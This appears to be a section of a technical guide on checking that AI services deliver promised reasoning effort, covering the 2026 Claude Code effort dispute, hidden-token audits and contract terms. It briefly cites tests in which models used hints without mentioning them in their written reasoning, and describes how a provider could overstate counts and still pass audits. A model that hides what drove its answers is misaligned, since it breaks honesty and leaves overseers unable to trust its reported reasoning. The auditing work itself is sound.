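OWASP recommends timeouts, limits on queued actions and "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of a service running under heavy load. For a safety-relevant task, the operator has to decide in advance which part to keep. Shutting down the less important functions first is safer than reducing the compute for every answer without telling users. Both would follow OWASP's advice, but the second would produce weaker answers that aren't marked as weaker, and these do the most harm.

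Anthropic lets a customer divide its account into workspaces, each with its own rate and spending limits. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. A hospital could put an assistant that reads outside web pages in the restricted workspace and its dose checker in another. An attack through a web page then could not use up the dose checker's allowance.

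## Checking that the promised computation was spent

A service that lowers its effort when a customer reaches a quota can tell the customer so. If it lowers effort for any other reason, the customer may never find out, because most providers hide the model's reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for this reasoning in session logs saved on a local computer and finding a 600-character encrypted signature and no text. Anthropic holds the key, and its API returns a summary of the reasoning instead.

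### Reasoning as a credence good

A credence good is a product or service whose buyers can't tell how much of it they needed, even after using it. If a mechanic replaces four parts and the car runs, for example, the driver still doesn't know whether replacing one would have been enough. Sun and colleagues apply the term to reasoning effort. A user can't tell from a correct answer at high effort whether low effort would have been enough, or from a wrong answer at low effort whether more reasoning would have fixed it.

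A customer whose provider hides the reasoning can't inspect it and has only a token count, which the provider supplies. If the provider reports 10,000 reasoning tokens but generated 2,000, it has overcharged the customer and broken any promised minimum above 2,000. Most research on this problem concerns overcharging, but the same checks matter to an operator who needs a minimum amount of computation.

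### The dispute over Claude Code's default effort

In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort by default. Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March. Many users later complained that the tool had become worse, and Fortune reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions.

Some of the complaints were about secrecy. Anthropic had announced the medium default for Max and Team subscribers in its release notes of 4 March, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, and says a dialog in the product explained it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* nevertheless claims there was no public announcement. One developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they learned of the change only after output quality had dropped, and lost about a day's work as a result.

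The most detailed user measurements come from benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis of 6,852 session files. It estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of the encrypted signature. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 in the 7,146 cases where both were available. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* attributes an analysis with matching figures to Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD.

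| Period in 2026 | Estimated median reasoning (characters) |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March | 600 |

Most of the fall came before Anthropic changed the default, so that change cannot explain most of the fall. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) named another possible cause, which is that Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched. The high baseline ends on 8 February, so the table probably compares two models as well as two settings.

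The analysis has other weaknesses. Claude wrote it from one user's logs, and that user's recorded requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, partly because they were running many more agents at once. The analysis also links the decline in quality to Anthropic hiding the reasoning text, a change that reached all of this user's sessions between 5 and 12 March. Cherny replied that this changed only the display. The default effort had changed the same week, so one cannot tell from the timing alone which change mattered.

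Anthropic published its fullest account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in late April. Cherny had earlier called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users, but the update calls the switch to it "the wrong tradeoff" and identifies two other faults. The last two columns of the table show whether two common checks could have revealed each problem.

| Problem | In effect | Log of the effort setting | Repeated test questions |
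|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes | Perhaps, but Anthropic's tests found medium only slightly worse |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No | Only if the test included an idle session |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | No | Anthropic's first tests missed it; a broader set found a 3% drop |

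The end date in the first row may not apply to everyone. Anthropic restored high effort for Team, Enterprise, API-key and cloud-platform users, according to its release notes for 7 April, but the notes don't mention individual Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic says that by 23 April every user had a default effort of high or above.

The fault that deleted earlier reasoning also increased usage per session, because Claude Code could reuse less of the stored history. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A customer who took the higher usage as a sign of more reasoning would have been wrong.

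These explanations come from Anthropic, which also says that customers calling the model directly through the API were unaffected. Anthropic says it lowered the default because long waits made the interface appear frozen. IBTimes UK repeats social media speculation that the real reason was a chip shortage, but gives no evidence that this drove the decision.

### Token counts and request logs

The easiest check is to record the effort setting sent with each request and the reasoning-token count returned. Claude Code sends its default to the model as an ordinary request parameter, so a gateway that logged requests would have shown the change on 4 March. The logged setting is proof of what the customer requested. The token count depends on the provider's reporting, but if the provider is honest, it is enough to reveal that a model has started to stop early. The log analysis includes a request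 that Anthropic report this count to Claude Code users even when it hides the reasoning text.

Large changes in response length can be detected from a small number of responses. Suppose about two-thirds of responses are within a factor of 2.7 of the median length. If the median then falls by two-thirds, about 15 responses from before the change and 15 from after are enough to detect it in most cases. Detecting a 20% fall takes about 315 from each period. The operator should compare responses to similar questions, since easier questions also produce shorter reasoning.

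### Repeating test questions

A token count cannot show whether answers have become worse, so the operator also needs questions with known answers. Suppose a system used to get 90% right and the operator wants to notice a fall to 85%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (its power), the number of independent questions needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

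Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 680 questions. At 10,000 reasoning tokens per question, a round on Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $136, not counting input and visible answers. Detecting a fall to 88% takes about 3,800 questions.

Using the same questions in both periods can reduce the number needed. If 7% of the answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 280 questions are enough to detect the five-point drop in accuracy. The operator should keep the questions private and mix them with ordinary traffic, so that the provider cannot recognise them and treat them differently.

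Weekly tests need a stricter threshold than 5%, at which an operator would expect two or three false alarms a year from a system that never changed. A 0.1% threshold reduces this to about one every 19 years, but raises the number of questions needed per test from 680 to about 1,500.

Rare dangerous errors need other checks. If their rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a round of 680 questions has a 26% chance of containing none. Detecting that change would take the 23,500 questions per period calculated earlier for comparing two budgets. Monitoring a common behaviour that tends to precede the error is more practical. In the Claude Code logs, the share of edits to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. About 30 independent edits from each period would be enough to detect a change that large, although edits from one session are not independent. A hospital could track how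 often its assistant looks up a drug before recommending a dose. It should also have clinicians review a random sample of live answers, investigate every reported incident, and regularly retest the cases that have gone wrong before.

### Detecting a substituted model

A provider could also save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists rank-based statistical tests among the ways to detect this. In a simple version, the tester collects 99 answers to a question from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service, then scores and ranks all 100. If the models and settings are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank. If the service's answers tend to rank near one end over many questions, that is evidence that the models or settings differ.

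For an open model, the customer can run the trusted copy themselves. For a closed model, the best reference is usually a set of answers saved earlier from the same service. Comparing new answers with these can reveal a later change, but it cannot show that the original model was genuine. The test also cannot identify the cause of a change, since a lower effort level or a new system prompt could shift the ranks just as a different model would.

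### Auditing hidden tokens

Researchers have proposed several ways to check a reported token count without showing the customer the reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) relies on a trusted third-party auditor. The provider divides the hidden trace into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to fingerprints of them in a hash tree, which makes later changes detectable. The auditor uses the tree to check the count, then samples blocks to check whether the tokens in each block fit together and whether the block is related to the answer. In its own experiments, CoIn detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. Before accusing a provider, a customer would also need to know how often the method flags honest ones.

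*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) presents PALACE, a method that trains a model to predict the length of the reasoning from the question and answer, and flags bills that differ too much from the prediction. A model might reach the same short answer after 500 tokens or 5,000, so the auditor has to tolerate large differences, which makes the method poorly suited to checking a promised minimum.

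Velasco and colleagues (2025) address services that show the full reasoning text. The token count can still be disputed because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. Their auditor estimates the expected count for each response and keeps a running score that rises when the provider reports more than expected. If the estimates are unbiased and the provider is honest, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20 times its starting value. The auditor can therefore check the score after every response without accumulating false alarms, which the weekly accuracy test does not allow.

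Hoque and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could pass all three audits while overstating its token counts, because the provider controls much of the evidence. It could overstate them by up to 51% in the best case and 1,469% in the worst. Audits like these can still expose careless or crude overbilling.

### Proof from hardware or cryptography

Stronger proof has to come from something the provider cannot alter. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement about what it ran. Hoque and colleagues suggest using one as a token meter that counts tokens and issues a signed receipt for each request. This settles disputes about how visible text divides into tokens. For hidden reasoning, the receipt shows that the tokens passed through the meter but not that the model generated them while answering.

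To show that it spent the promised computation, the provider could run the whole model inside protected hardware or supply a cryptographic proof. A trusted third party could also repeat the computation. Hoque and colleagues discuss these options but do not build them, and they describe the overhead of running them at scale as an open problem.

| Check | What a pass supports | What the customer still takes on trust |
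|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The submitted trace has the billed length and relates to the answer | That the model wrote this trace for this request |
| PALACE | The billed length is plausible for the question and answer | The provider's training data, and the exact length |
| Running statistical test | The reported counts roughly fit the visible text overall | The count for any one response |
| Token meter in protected hardware | The signed number of tokens passed through the meter | For hidden reasoning, that the model generated them |
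| Whole model in protected hardware, or a cryptographic proof | The stated model did the stated computation | The hardware maker or the proof system |

### Whether the reasoning was useful

A provider can bill accurately for 10,000 tokens that only repeat earlier text. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) therefore proposes that audits check whether the hidden tokens contributed to the answer, as well as whether the count is reasonable. Their contribution is hard to establish for a single response, even when the customer can read the trace. In tests by Anthropic, quoted in the Hacker News discussion, models used hints to reach their answers but often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

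An operator can measure the value of extra reasoning by rerunning a random sample of queries with less of it. Suppose a service handles a million queries at 10,000 reasoning tokens each, which costs $200,000 on Opus 5.5. Rerunning 2% of them at a lower effort level that averages 2,000 tokens costs another $800. If the two answers agree on 97% of these 20,000 queries, reviewers need to judge only the other 600 pairs. The operator should also rerun some queries at the original level, because answers sometimes change by chance. The experiment measures the average benefit of the extra reasoning, but it can't show whether a particular answer needed it.

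### Contract terms a customer can check

A promise to use "high effort" is hard to enforce because providers implement effort levels in different ways. Sun and colleagues want providers to specify what each level controls, including how many tokens are used and how long an agent works. A contract can turn these specifications into terms the customer can test.

| Term | How to check it |
|---|---|
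| The provider keeps the model version fixed | Log the version named in each response and repeat the private test questions |
| The provider keeps the effort level fixed | Log the setting sent and compare reasoning-token counts with those from the acceptance test |
| The provider gives notice of changes, for example 30 days | Compare the notices with release notes and with any sudden shift in the test results |
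| The provider reports every truncated response | Send hard questions with a very small cap and confirm that each cut-off reply is marked |
| Reasoning on an agreed set of questions meets a minimum length | Rerun the set and compare both length and accuracy with the original results |

The version term should state what happens when the provider retires a model. The Claude Code release of 4 March removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Anthropic's own service and automatically moved users with either model pinned to Opus 4.6. For a safety-relevant task, it is safer for requests to fail with a clear error until the operator has tested the replacement.

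Notice should cover system prompts and the handling of conversation history as well as effort, since two of the three Claude Code problems occurred without a change to the effort setting. It should also go to a named person at the customer's organisation, because whoever is responsible for safety may never see a dialog shown to individual users.

Some product controls offer less protection than they seem to. In June 2026, Anthropic began letting administrators require an approved range of Claude Code versions. This restricts the software on the user's computer but not the service behind it. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) describes a September setting, `maxEffortLevel`, that caps effort but doesn't set a minimum. A hospital that needs one would still have to set the effort level on every request and check the counts that come back.
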